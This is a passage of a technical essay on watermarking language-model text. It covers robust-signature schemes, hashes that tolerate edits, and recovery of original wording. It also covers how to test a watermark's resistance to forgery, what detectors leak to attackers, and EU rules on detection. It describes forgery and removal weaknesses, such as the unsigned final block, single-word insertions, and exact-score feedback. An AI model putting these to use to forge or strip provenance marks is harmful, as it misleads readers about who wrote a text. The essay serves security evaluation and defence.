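A long response can contain several signatures, and the detector needs only one intact. An excerpt must be about twice as long as an opening and its signature combined to be sure of containing a complete pair. At the measured lengths, that is 2,000 to 4,000 unchanged tokens. Fairoze and colleagues name the length of text required and how easily the watermark can be removed as the main barriers to general use.

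### A hash that can tell whether two texts are close

Lin and colleagues keep the idea of hiding each signature in the text that follows, but replace the ordinary signature with one that tolerates edits. For this they use a property-preserving hash, a tool that the cryptographers Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019. Like any hash, it turns a text y into a shorter digest h(y). Unlike an ordinary hash, it comes with a procedure that compares two digests:

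Eval(h(y), h(y′)) = 1 if y and y′ differ in at most a share δ of their positions, and 0 otherwise

The comparison has to be right even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses both texts.

A seven-bit text shows how a digest can do this. To compute the digest, we write the position of each 1 as a three-digit binary number and add these numbers column by column, recording 1 if a column's total is odd and 0 if it is even. The text 1011001 has ones at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so its digest is 001. If somebody flips the fifth bit, the digest becomes 100. Adding the two digests in the same way gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the changed bit.

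Three bits are therefore enough to locate any single change in seven bits. Two changes would point to a wrong position, so the digest also includes an ordinary hash of the original. The checker undoes the apparent change, hashes the result and compares it with the hash in the digest. Practical constructions use larger error-correcting codes that can locate many changes. Lin and colleagues mainly use a variant in which the checker has the full suspect text and needs a digest only of the original.

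This hash compares wording, but a provider might prefer to compare meaning. Lin and colleagues discuss a 2025 study that explored something similar for images. The signature covered the output of a neural network meant to give similar-looking images similar numbers. The researchers could easily find images that looked different but had nearly the same numbers, which made the guarantee against forgery meaningless. Lin and colleagues' hash has a proof that efficient attackers cannot find such pairs, but only for a much cruder idea of similarity.

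### Signing a response block by block

A robust signature on a text y consists of its digest and an ordinary signature on that digest:

σ = (h(y), τ), where τ = Sign(private key, h(y))

To check σ against a suspect text, the detector first uses the public key to confirm that τ is a valid signature on h(y). It then uses the digest to test whether the suspect text is close to y. Small edits no longer invalidate the signature because the provider signed the digest of the original text.

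The watermark divides each response into blocks of n bits. Suppose a model writes a museum guide in three blocks, with opening hours in block A, ticket prices in block B and directions in block C:

1. The model writes block A. As no block comes before it, the system hides random bits in it instead of a signature.
2. The system computes the robust signature of A and hides it in block B as the model writes B.
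3. The system computes the robust signature of B and hides it in block C.

The detector extracts A's signature from B and checks it against A, then extracts B's signature from C and checks it against B. It flags the text only if both checks succeed.

If someone replaces a few words in each block, the detector can still read the signatures and will find A and B close to the signed originals. If someone replaces A with unrelated text, the detector can still read the original A's signature in B, but the new text doesn't match it. Replacing B also fails, because the new text would have to carry A's signature and be close enough to the original B to match the signature in C.

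No later block carries block C's signature, so someone can replace C with a new final block that carries B's signature and still pass the check. In the version with a public detector, the key for hiding messages is also public, so anyone with an open model can do this. Lin and colleagues call this a "subtle gap" and hope that better ways of hiding messages will narrow it. It could be serious for a provider, since the forged final block might contain a paragraph that causes a scandal.

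This is the same weakness as in the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues, but it affects less of the text. Their signature protects a few words and leaves the thousand or more tokens after them unprotected, whereas here every block except the last has its own signature. With three blocks, a third of the checked text is unprotected, and with ten blocks, a tenth.

### Why a forger fails

Suppose a forger submits a block t with a robust signature (z, τ) that passes the check, even though t is far from every block the provider signed with it. Either the provider issued (z, τ) or it did not.

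If the provider never issued the signature, the forger has created a new valid one without the private key. This would break the ordinary signature scheme, which Lin and colleagues require to be strongly unforgeable, meaning that an efficient attacker cannot even produce a second signature on a message the provider has already signed.

If the provider did issue the pair, then z is the digest of a genuine block y. The forger's block is far from y, yet the comparison classified the two as close. The forger has therefore found two texts that the property-preserving hash compares incorrectly, which the hash's definition rules out for efficient attackers.

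Each case has a negligible probability, so the forger's total chance of success is also negligible. This argument doesn't depend on how the system hides its signatures, and it holds even if the hiding method produces many false positives of its own. With pseudorandom codes alone, a text unlike anything the model wrote can be close enough to a hidden codeword for the detector to flag it. In the new scheme, the detector would decode some message from such a text, but would flag the text only if that message were a valid signature on the block before it.

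For chains of three or more blocks, a longer version of the proof shows that the protected blocks must also come from a single response, in their original order, so a forger can't combine the opening hours from one answer with the ticket prices from another.

### What the theorem guarantees

The detector checks chains of r blocks, where the provider can choose any r of at least 2. Two statements hold for every efficient attacker, except with negligible probability:

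- The detector flags a text if it contains r blocks in a row that are close, block by block, to r consecutive blocks of one genuine response.
- If the detector flags an attacker's text, that text contains r − 1 blocks in a row that are close to r − 1 consecutive blocks of one response the attacker received.

Two blocks are "close" if they differ in at most a share δ of their bits when compared position by position, so the guarantee covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions. The blocks must also line up with the original ones. The detector tries every starting point in a suspect text, so unrelated text before a copied passage doesn't prevent detection. But if an excerpt starts in the middle of a block, the rest of that block doesn't count, so an excerpt must be almost r + 1 blocks long to guarantee that it contains r complete blocks.

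Lin and colleagues describe two versions that hide the signatures in different ways.

| | Secret-key version | Public-key version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run the detector | The provider and people it authorises | Anyone |
| How a block carries a signature | A pseudorandom code | Hashes of short pieces, as in the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues |
| Substitutions tolerated in each block | A fixed share of the bits, below 25% | A share that shrinks as the blocks get longer |
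| Further restriction on edits | None | The first piece of each block must stay exactly the same |
| Assumptions, besides secure hashes and signatures | Learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers with subexponential running time | Hash functions behave like truly random functions |

In the public-key version, the tolerated share is proportional to 1/(ℓ log n), where ℓ is the length of a piece in bits. The method of Fairoze and colleagues needs a whole piece to carry each bit, which leaves little room for the digest, and a digest must be longer to locate more changes. The first piece must stay unchanged because the detector uses it to unmask the hidden bits. Unlike Fairoze and colleagues, Lin and colleagues hash the other pieces separately, so an edit to one piece spoils only the bit it carries.

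Despite its name, the secret-key version still protects chains of two blocks against forgery if its verification key leaks, because that protection comes entirely from the signatures. The leak may make the mark easier to remove. For longer chains, the proof that all the protected blocks come from one response in the right order also requires the verification key to stay secret.

### Getting the original passage back

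In the seven-bit example, comparing the digests showed where the text had changed. Lin and colleagues use this to have the detector return the original wording, a property they call recoverability. The detector needs only the suspect text and the verification key, without a stored conversation, the prompt or access to the model.

They also prove that any property-preserving hash of this kind allows recovery of the original text, even if it outputs only "close" or "far". Suppose the hash tolerates up to 50 changed bits. The checker flips the bits of the suspect text one by one until the result changes from "close" to "far", then undoes the last flip. The text now differs from the original in exactly 50 places. Flipping a wrong bit brings it closer to the original, so the result stays "close", while flipping a correct bit changes the result to "far". Testing every bit this way reveals the whole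 original. For a block of 5,000 bits, the two stages take at most about 10,000 comparisons.

Recoverability addresses the problem of malicious edits. If someone changes "open on Mondays" to "closed on Mondays" in the first block of the museum guide, the detector still flags the guide, but it also returns the original block, which says the museum is open. A reader can compare the two and see that the model did not write the false claim. This works only if the edit is a substitution and stays within the number of changes the scheme tolerates. Lin and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker cannot make the detector return a passage that the model did not write.

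The detector recovers every block of a chain except the last, which is unprotected. Displaying the recovered passage makes the final block less dangerous, because readers can see which part of the text the detector has verified. Lin and colleagues suggest that a teacher could use recovery to see what a student took from a model and judge whether the use was acceptable.

Recovery could also expose things that people removed on purpose. If a lawyer replaces a client's name with another name of the same length before publishing a marked text, anyone with the public key may be able to restore the original. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this risk, but it follows from their construction because the hidden digest contains the information needed to undo small changes. Publishing a detector that outputs only yes or no wouldn't prevent this in the public-key version, since anyone can write a program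 that performs the recovery.

### Comparing the detector with a perfect record

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* offers a standard for judging such guarantees. Song and Shahabi start from an imaginary ledger of every prompt and response, and add a rule that determines which passages in it count as the model's own. The rule must classify each passage as soon as it is complete, and later text cannot reverse a decision to count it. A provider can also choose how much editing to tolerate, and the rule then covers every text close enough to a passage that counts.

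A watermark is faithful to the rule if every efficient attacker who can query the model and the detector satisfies

Pr[the detector's answer on t differs from the rule's answer on t] ≤ negl(λ)

where t is the text the attacker submits. The two answers can differ because of a false positive or a false negative, so a single definition covers both forgery and removal, and the rule states what a positive result means.

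Providers have good reasons not to keep an actual ledger. Some business customers pay for a service that retains no data, and if the public could check texts against the ledger, the provider would have to share every update. A watermark replaces the ledger with a key that the provider generates before the first conversation and never has to update.

But a detector whose key never changes can't always match a growing ledger. Suppose a passage will count as the model's own once the model has written one more bit. An attacker guesses that bit and submits the completed passage to the detector. Under the ledger, the passage doesn't count yet. If the guess is right, which happens about half the time when the bit is a coin toss, the passage counts a moment later. The detector gives the same answer both times, so one of its answers is wrong. Song and Shahabi avoid this by allowing queries only at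 the boundaries between long blocks, since nobody can guess a whole block in advance.

They show that a watermark based on ideal pseudorandom codes is faithful for an artificial model that chooses every bit by a fair coin toss. For real models, the same method still limits false negatives in sufficiently unpredictable text, but attackers can cause false positives. Song and Shahabi also sketch what an unforgeable watermark should guarantee when attackers hold the detector's key, and conjecture that cryptographers can build the necessary tools. Two months later, in February 2026, they and Lin published the construction with robust signatures.

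That construction is nearly faithful, but it leaves a gap between its two guarantees. If a text matches r − 1 consecutive blocks of a response and then continues differently, the theorem allows the detector either to flag it or not, so no fixed rule based on the ledger predicts the detector's answer in every case.

Signatures also create a problem with copied text, such as the page of *The Hobbit* that Song and Shahabi don't want to attribute to the model. Statistical watermarks barely mark such text, but the scheme of Lin and colleagues signs every block followed by another. If a user asks for a copied page followed by an original story, the story can carry a valid signature of the page. This doesn't violate unforgeability, since the model did output the page, but an attacker could get the provider's signature on a text chosen in advance. A provider could prevent this by leaving very predictable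 blocks unsigned.

### How far the scheme is from practical use

Unlike Fairoze and colleagues, who have a working program, Lin and colleagues report no implementation or experiments. They prove that their scheme is secure if its keys and blocks are large enough, but the proofs don't specify the sizes needed. Rough calculations show that these requirements are demanding.

The secret-key version needs text far less predictable than ordinary prose. Its pseudorandom codes tolerate errors in fewer than 25% of the bits, and errors arise even before anyone edits the text. If the model gives a bit a probability p of being 1, the text differs from the codeword at that position with probability |½ − p|. Song and Shahabi use the sum of these values to decide which blocks are random enough to count. To keep the average below 25%, the text needs more than half a bit of entropy per bit on average. With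 each token encoded as 17 bits, that is over 8.5 bits of entropy per token, equivalent to choosing among about 360 equally likely tokens at every step.

The entropy condition in Lin and colleagues' theorem is even stricter, and no model can satisfy it as printed. It requires at least 4√(½ − ε) bits of min-entropy per bit of text, where min-entropy measures how improbable the most likely outcome is and ε is below ¼. That is always more than 2 bits, but a bit of text can hold at most 1. A better error estimate should give a condition that some models could meet, though the text would still have to be very unpredictable. The general method would still work with any other way of hiding messages that meets its requirements.

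The digest is also large. To locate changes in up to 5% of a block's bits, it needs at least 29% as many bits as the block itself. Replacing a token changes about half of its bits on average, so changing 5% of the bits corresponds to replacing one token in ten. The next block would have to carry about 4.9 hidden bits per token for the digest alone. A digest that tolerated replacing only one token in 50 would still need about 1.4 bits per token.

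The public-key version can work with more predictable text by using longer pieces, but it needs very long blocks. In tests by Fairoze and colleagues, hiding 328 bits took about 1,000 tokens. A robust signature would also need an ordinary hash, typically of 256 bits, which brings the total to 584 bits, or about 1,800 tokens. A chain of three blocks would then take more than 5,000 tokens, much longer than most chatbot answers, and would still not tolerate a single edit. Tolerating each replaced token would add roughly 130 bits to the digest, and so about 400 tokens to every block.

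Insertions and deletions are a problem for both versions. If someone adds a word near the beginning of a block, all the later words shift by one position, so comparing by position finds differences almost everywhere. Suppose a response has five blocks and someone inserts a word in the middle of the third. With chains of two blocks, the detector can still find the first two or the last two. With chains of three, every chain includes the damaged block, so a single added word removes the mark.

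Lin and colleagues believe that signatures robust to a small number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the text are achievable, but they have not built them. The hidden messages would have to survive the same edits. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra constructed pseudorandom codes that tolerate insertions and deletions, but their guarantee covers only edits made by someone who has not seen other marked text.

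## How should a claim of non-extractability be tested?

The text watermarks that large providers have announced come without a proof against forgery, so testing how well one resists forgery means trying to forge it. The provider's own staff can do this, or an auditor can with the provider's cooperation. The testers have to fix the budget, the threshold and the definition of success before they start, because the same attack can look harmless or serious depending on those choices.

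### Setting up the test

Take the earlier example of a testable claim: with 20,000 responses and no access to the detector, an attacker will get at most 1% of 400-token forgeries past a false positive rate of one in 1,000. A test could run as follows:

1. The tester writes down what the attackers may use. This includes the number of responses, the computing time, any access to the detector, and whether the attackers may choose the prompts or see token probabilities and unmarked text from the same model.
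2. The tester sets the detector's threshold and checks the false positive rate on unmarked texts of the same length and kind.
3. The attackers study the model's responses. They then lose access to the model, receive new prompts and write one text for each.
4. Judges who do not know the detector's verdicts rate the quality of the texts.
5. The tester counts the texts that are both good and flagged, then repeats the test with other budgets and other keys.

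The provider can run the whole test on a private copy of its system to avoid revealing anything about the key in public use. The test must use several keys because forgeries made under one key all depend on what the attackers learned about that key. If an attack fails under all ten of ten randomly drawn keys, it could still work under as many as 26% of all keys (at 95% confidence), however many texts the attackers wrote under each of the ten.

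The tester should also compare the attackers' success rate with three other rates. The first is how often the detector flags unmarked text from the attackers' own model, since An and colleagues found that a detector with a nominal false positive rate of one in 1,000 flagged up to 10% of such text. The second is how often the detector finds the mark in the watermarked model's real responses. If it does so only 20% of the time, a forgery rate of 5% is a quarter of the best anyone could expect. The third is how often the attackers' program can forge a simple red-green mark that other researchers have already forged with the same method. If it fails there as well, the program probably has a fault, and its failure against the new mark is not evidence that the mark resists extraction.

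Testers should measure an attack's success at several response budgets. Jovanović and colleagues would have missed the rise in their success against SynthID-Text if they had stopped at 30,000 responses. Against SelfHash, their success levelled off so early that limiting customers to 20,000 responses would not have protected the mark. A plot of success against the number of responses shows which case applies. The plotted line should never fall, because an attacker with more text can always ignore some of it. If a larger budget produces a worse result, the tester should plot the better result from the smaller budget instead.

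### What to count

A test must also judge the quality of the forgeries, as Jovanović and colleagues did with GPT-4. For attacks that rewrite an existing text, *RLSpoofer* (2026) requires the rewrite to keep the original meaning. In one of its comparisons, the detector flagged 94% of an attack's texts, but only 56% were both flagged and close enough in meaning to the original.

A test report should also give the attackers' success rate both as a share of all attempts and as a share of the good texts. Suppose the attackers make 100 attempts, 40 of the texts are good, and the detector flags 30 of those 40. The success rate over all attempts is 30%. But attackers can read their own texts before publishing, and if they discard the 60 bad ones, 75% of what they publish will pass. The first figure measures the attackers' effort, and the second measures the danger of each text they release.

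Tests should measure forgery at the detection threshold the provider uses. Puccetti notes that most studies measure detection at a false positive rate of 1%, while a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one human text in a million wrongly flagged. At 1%, a detector will wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human texts. A provider with a strict threshold can therefore learn little from forgery rates measured at 1%.

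The AUC, here the chance that a forgery scores higher than an unmarked text, doesn't reveal this problem. In a hypothetical attack A, 5% of the forgeries score far above any threshold and the rest score like unmarked text. In a hypothetical attack B, every forgery scores one standard deviation higher than it would have without the attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 52.5% | 76% |
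| Forgeries that pass at 1 false positive in 1,000 | about 5% | about 2% |
| Forgeries that pass at 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5% | about 0.01% |

Attack A gets more forgeries past both detectors than attack B, and at the stricter threshold it succeeds more than 500 times as often. Yet attack A's AUC is hardly better than guessing, while attack B's is much higher. The AUC weights all comparisons between forged and unmarked texts equally, and most of them involve scores far from the threshold. A mean z-score or a median p-value has a similar defect, because a forger can do great damage with only the best few texts.

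### How little a failed attack proves

If attackers try 100 forgeries and none passes, the true success rate may still be about 3%. At a success rate of 2.95%, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is (1 − 0.0295)¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. The last column below applies that limit to a forger who releases ten texts.

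| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence | Chance at that rate that at least one of ten forgeries passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Supporting the claim of at most 1% would therefore take about 300 attempts, all of them failures. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, though, an attacker who knew nothing would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one of 300 texts through by luck. If the test were extended to 473 attempts, one success would still be compatible with the claim at the same level of confidence.

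The same arithmetic applies to the false positive rate. To confirm by experiment that the rate is at most one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 unmarked texts with no false alarm. Confirming a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million. For very strict thresholds, providers have to rely partly on the mathematics of the test.

These limits describe only the attack that the tester ran. If a weak attack fails 3,000 times, the tester has a precise estimate of that attack's success rate only. The most dangerous attacker will use the best method available, so any measured success rate is a lower bound on the risk, apart from sampling error. For example, Jovanović and colleagues did not adapt their method to SynthID-Text, although their success against SelfHash had depended heavily on exploiting that scheme's smallest-hash rule.

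New attacks can also succeed against a scheme that had seemed safe. *RLSpoofer*, whose attack needs only 100 pairs of texts and no access to a detector, reports successful forgeries against all six schemes it tested. Weaker attacks had almost always failed against one of these schemes, even with up to 10,000 pairs.

An auditor should give the attackers a full description of the scheme and time to design an attack, and let them change their approach after a failure. The audit report should state how much effort they put in. "Two specialists failed after six weeks with the full design" is more informative than "the published attack failed", although neither rules out a better attack later. The provider has to repeat the test when somebody publishes a new attack.

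### What the detector gives away

Even a detector that answers only yes or no lets attackers check their forgeries before publishing them. If 4% of the forgeries pass, attackers will need 25 checks on average to find one that does.

Rate limits slow this down, but how much they help depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose each account may check 20 texts a day. If the false positive rate is one in 1,000, someone who knows nothing about the mark would need about 50 days to find a text that passes by luck. At one in a million, it would take about 137 years. The attacker whose forgeries pass 4% of the time needs little more than a day. A per-account limit also depends on how well the provider keeps one attacker from opening many accounts.

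Exact scores reveal much more to an attacker than a verdict does. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, turning one red token green raises the z-score by about 0.16. A detector that reports z to two decimal places shows the effect of every such change. One that reports only "found", "not found" or "uncertain" hides most of them, though changing a single word can still alter the verdict if the text is very close to a boundary. A provider can also add random noise to the score before comparing it with the threshold. The noise must be the same whenever someone submits the same text, or attackers could average it away.

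Some detectors show where in a document the mark appears. When Google's *SynthID Detector* opened to its first testers in 2025, it accepted text as well as images and audio, and it highlighted the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark. This helps a reader with a document of mixed origin, but it also helps a forger, who can submit a text with 20 separately judged passages and get 20 answers from one query.

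For these reasons, a provider may want to keep its detector private, but secrecy harms honest people. For example, a student whose school accuses them of using a model cannot check the essay and has to trust the school's reading of the result. Restricted access also fails if an attacker is an approved user or steals an approved user's login. A test should therefore include at least one team that can run as many detector checks as an approved user.

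European rules limit the provider's choice of who may use its detector. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires a public detector for any content the public may see. Providers may restrict detectors for watermarks in plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results may be unreliable or misleading. They must lift this restriction once more reliable and robust detectors become standard. But a detector that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary text does not make the mark harder to forge, and opening it to the public could make forgery easier just as people begin to trust its results.

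Several other provisions of the Code affect a provider's ability to stop misuse of the detector:

- Providers should protect the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark, and the Code encourages rate limits. But the expert groups must have free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests".
- Providers must delete submitted texts immediately after checking them. They may keep minimal traffic logs to prevent abuse, but without the texts it is harder to notice that one person has submitted hundreds of versions of the same paragraph.
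- Users can download a digitally signed copy of a detection result. If a forgery passes, the forger can obtain an authentic certificate to go with it.
- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their detectors work together, for example through a common method for sending each text to the right detector.

Puccetti proposes a similar arrangement, a central public website that would pass each text to every participating provider. This would be convenient for readers, but each provider would see requests from the site rather than from individual users, so the site itself would have to limit how often each person could use it.

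### What EU documents say about forgery

Puccetti's study is one of the *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, which the European Commission ordered to inform the Code and published in May 2026. Puccetti rates the learnability of each kind of marking on a five-step scale: evident, easily learnable, learnable, hidden and unlearnable. This rating is part of the study's assessment of reliability, which covers resistance to forgery and consistent performance across subjects and writing styles. Puccetti rates digitally signed metadata "unlearnable" and watermarking "hidden", the second-best rating, which means that outsiders can partly learn the mark but need considerable expertise.

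The rating is too coarse to use as a test result. It covers every text watermark, from a single fixed green list to schemes with cryptographic proofs, and it leaves out how many responses an attacker needs and how often the forgeries pass. The expertise an attacker needs is also a poor measure of security, since a published attack takes far less skill to run than to invent. Puccetti acknowledges elsewhere in the study that forgery becomes feasible with a large amount of marked text. The study presents its author's opinion, not the Commission's official position.

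The final Code, which followed in June, however, never uses the words "forgery" or "spoofing" in its rules for providers. The rules define reliability as how accurately a detector identifies the origin of content, and require providers to measure error rates on unaltered samples of different lengths, subjects and styles, including samples that do not carry the provider's mark. A watermark that anyone could forge might do very well on these measurements, because none of the samples would come from an attacker.

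The robustness requirement covers forgery without naming it. Providers must assess how well their marks withstand "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks". They must also measure whether their systems can detect tampering with a mark to "misrepresent the origin of the content". Copying a provider's mark onto someone else's text would fit this description, so a provider that tested only for removal would miss part of the requirement.

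A single statistical watermark is badly suited to the tampering requirement because its detector gives the same positive result for a good forgery as for a genuine response. A fragile second mark or a digital signature could sometimes reveal the forgery. The Code allows for such difficulties by requiring robustness only as far as is technically feasible.

The Code also leaves the design of the test to the provider, who chooses which attacks are plausible threats. It sets no minimum number of responses for the attackers to study, no required false positive rate and no maximum success rate for forgeries. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may use internal ones, and they can choose whether to hire independent experts to attack the mark. The Code does not require providers to publish the results, although national authorities can ask for their compliance documents and for access to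 their marking and detection systems.

These gaps matter because, according to the European Commission, companies that sign the Code can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the AI Act. Other companies have to prove that their own measures are adequate. An authority that wanted stronger evidence could ask a signatory for the success curve described above, along with the attackers' budget and the number of attempts.

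### What providers have made public

For the three large deployments, outsiders know the general type of watermark but not enough to predict how well it resists forgery.

| | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of watermark | A version of SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text | textGrain, which combines red-green and Gumbel-max ideas |
| Settings in use | Context width not published | Not disclosed; the published tests used four preceding tokens | Not disclosed |
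| Detection | No error rates on the help page | Published tests of the scheme on open models | About 80% of 200-token and 95% of 400-token psychology passages, at a 1% false positive rate |
| Resistance to forgery | No figure on the help page | No figure in Google's original study; outside tests on copies ranged from almost no success to 87% | The reported figures cover detection and editing |
| Who can check text | Approved organisations | Testers and a waiting list at first; access is now widening | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

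Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the detector as opening to everyone after trials with journalists and media professionals. If public access covers text, a test of Gemini's watermark should assume that the attacker can check drafts with the detector. Neither of the outside tests on copies of the watermark assumed this.

Changing the sampling settings can make the mark unreliable on six older models that Anthropic lists, so a tester should assume that attackers can get both marked and largely unmarked text from the same model. Access to unmarked text made little difference to the 2024 counting attack, but it might help other methods more.

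Experiments on open copies can't show how well Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark would resist attack, because the testers have to guess the settings, and the context width alone can determine whether an attack usually succeeds or fails. Anyone can collect thousands of responses from the real models and write forgeries based on them, but only someone with access to the detector can find out how many it would accept. The Code entitles independent researchers, among others, to that access, so they could run the whole test on a deployed watermark without knowing its settings.
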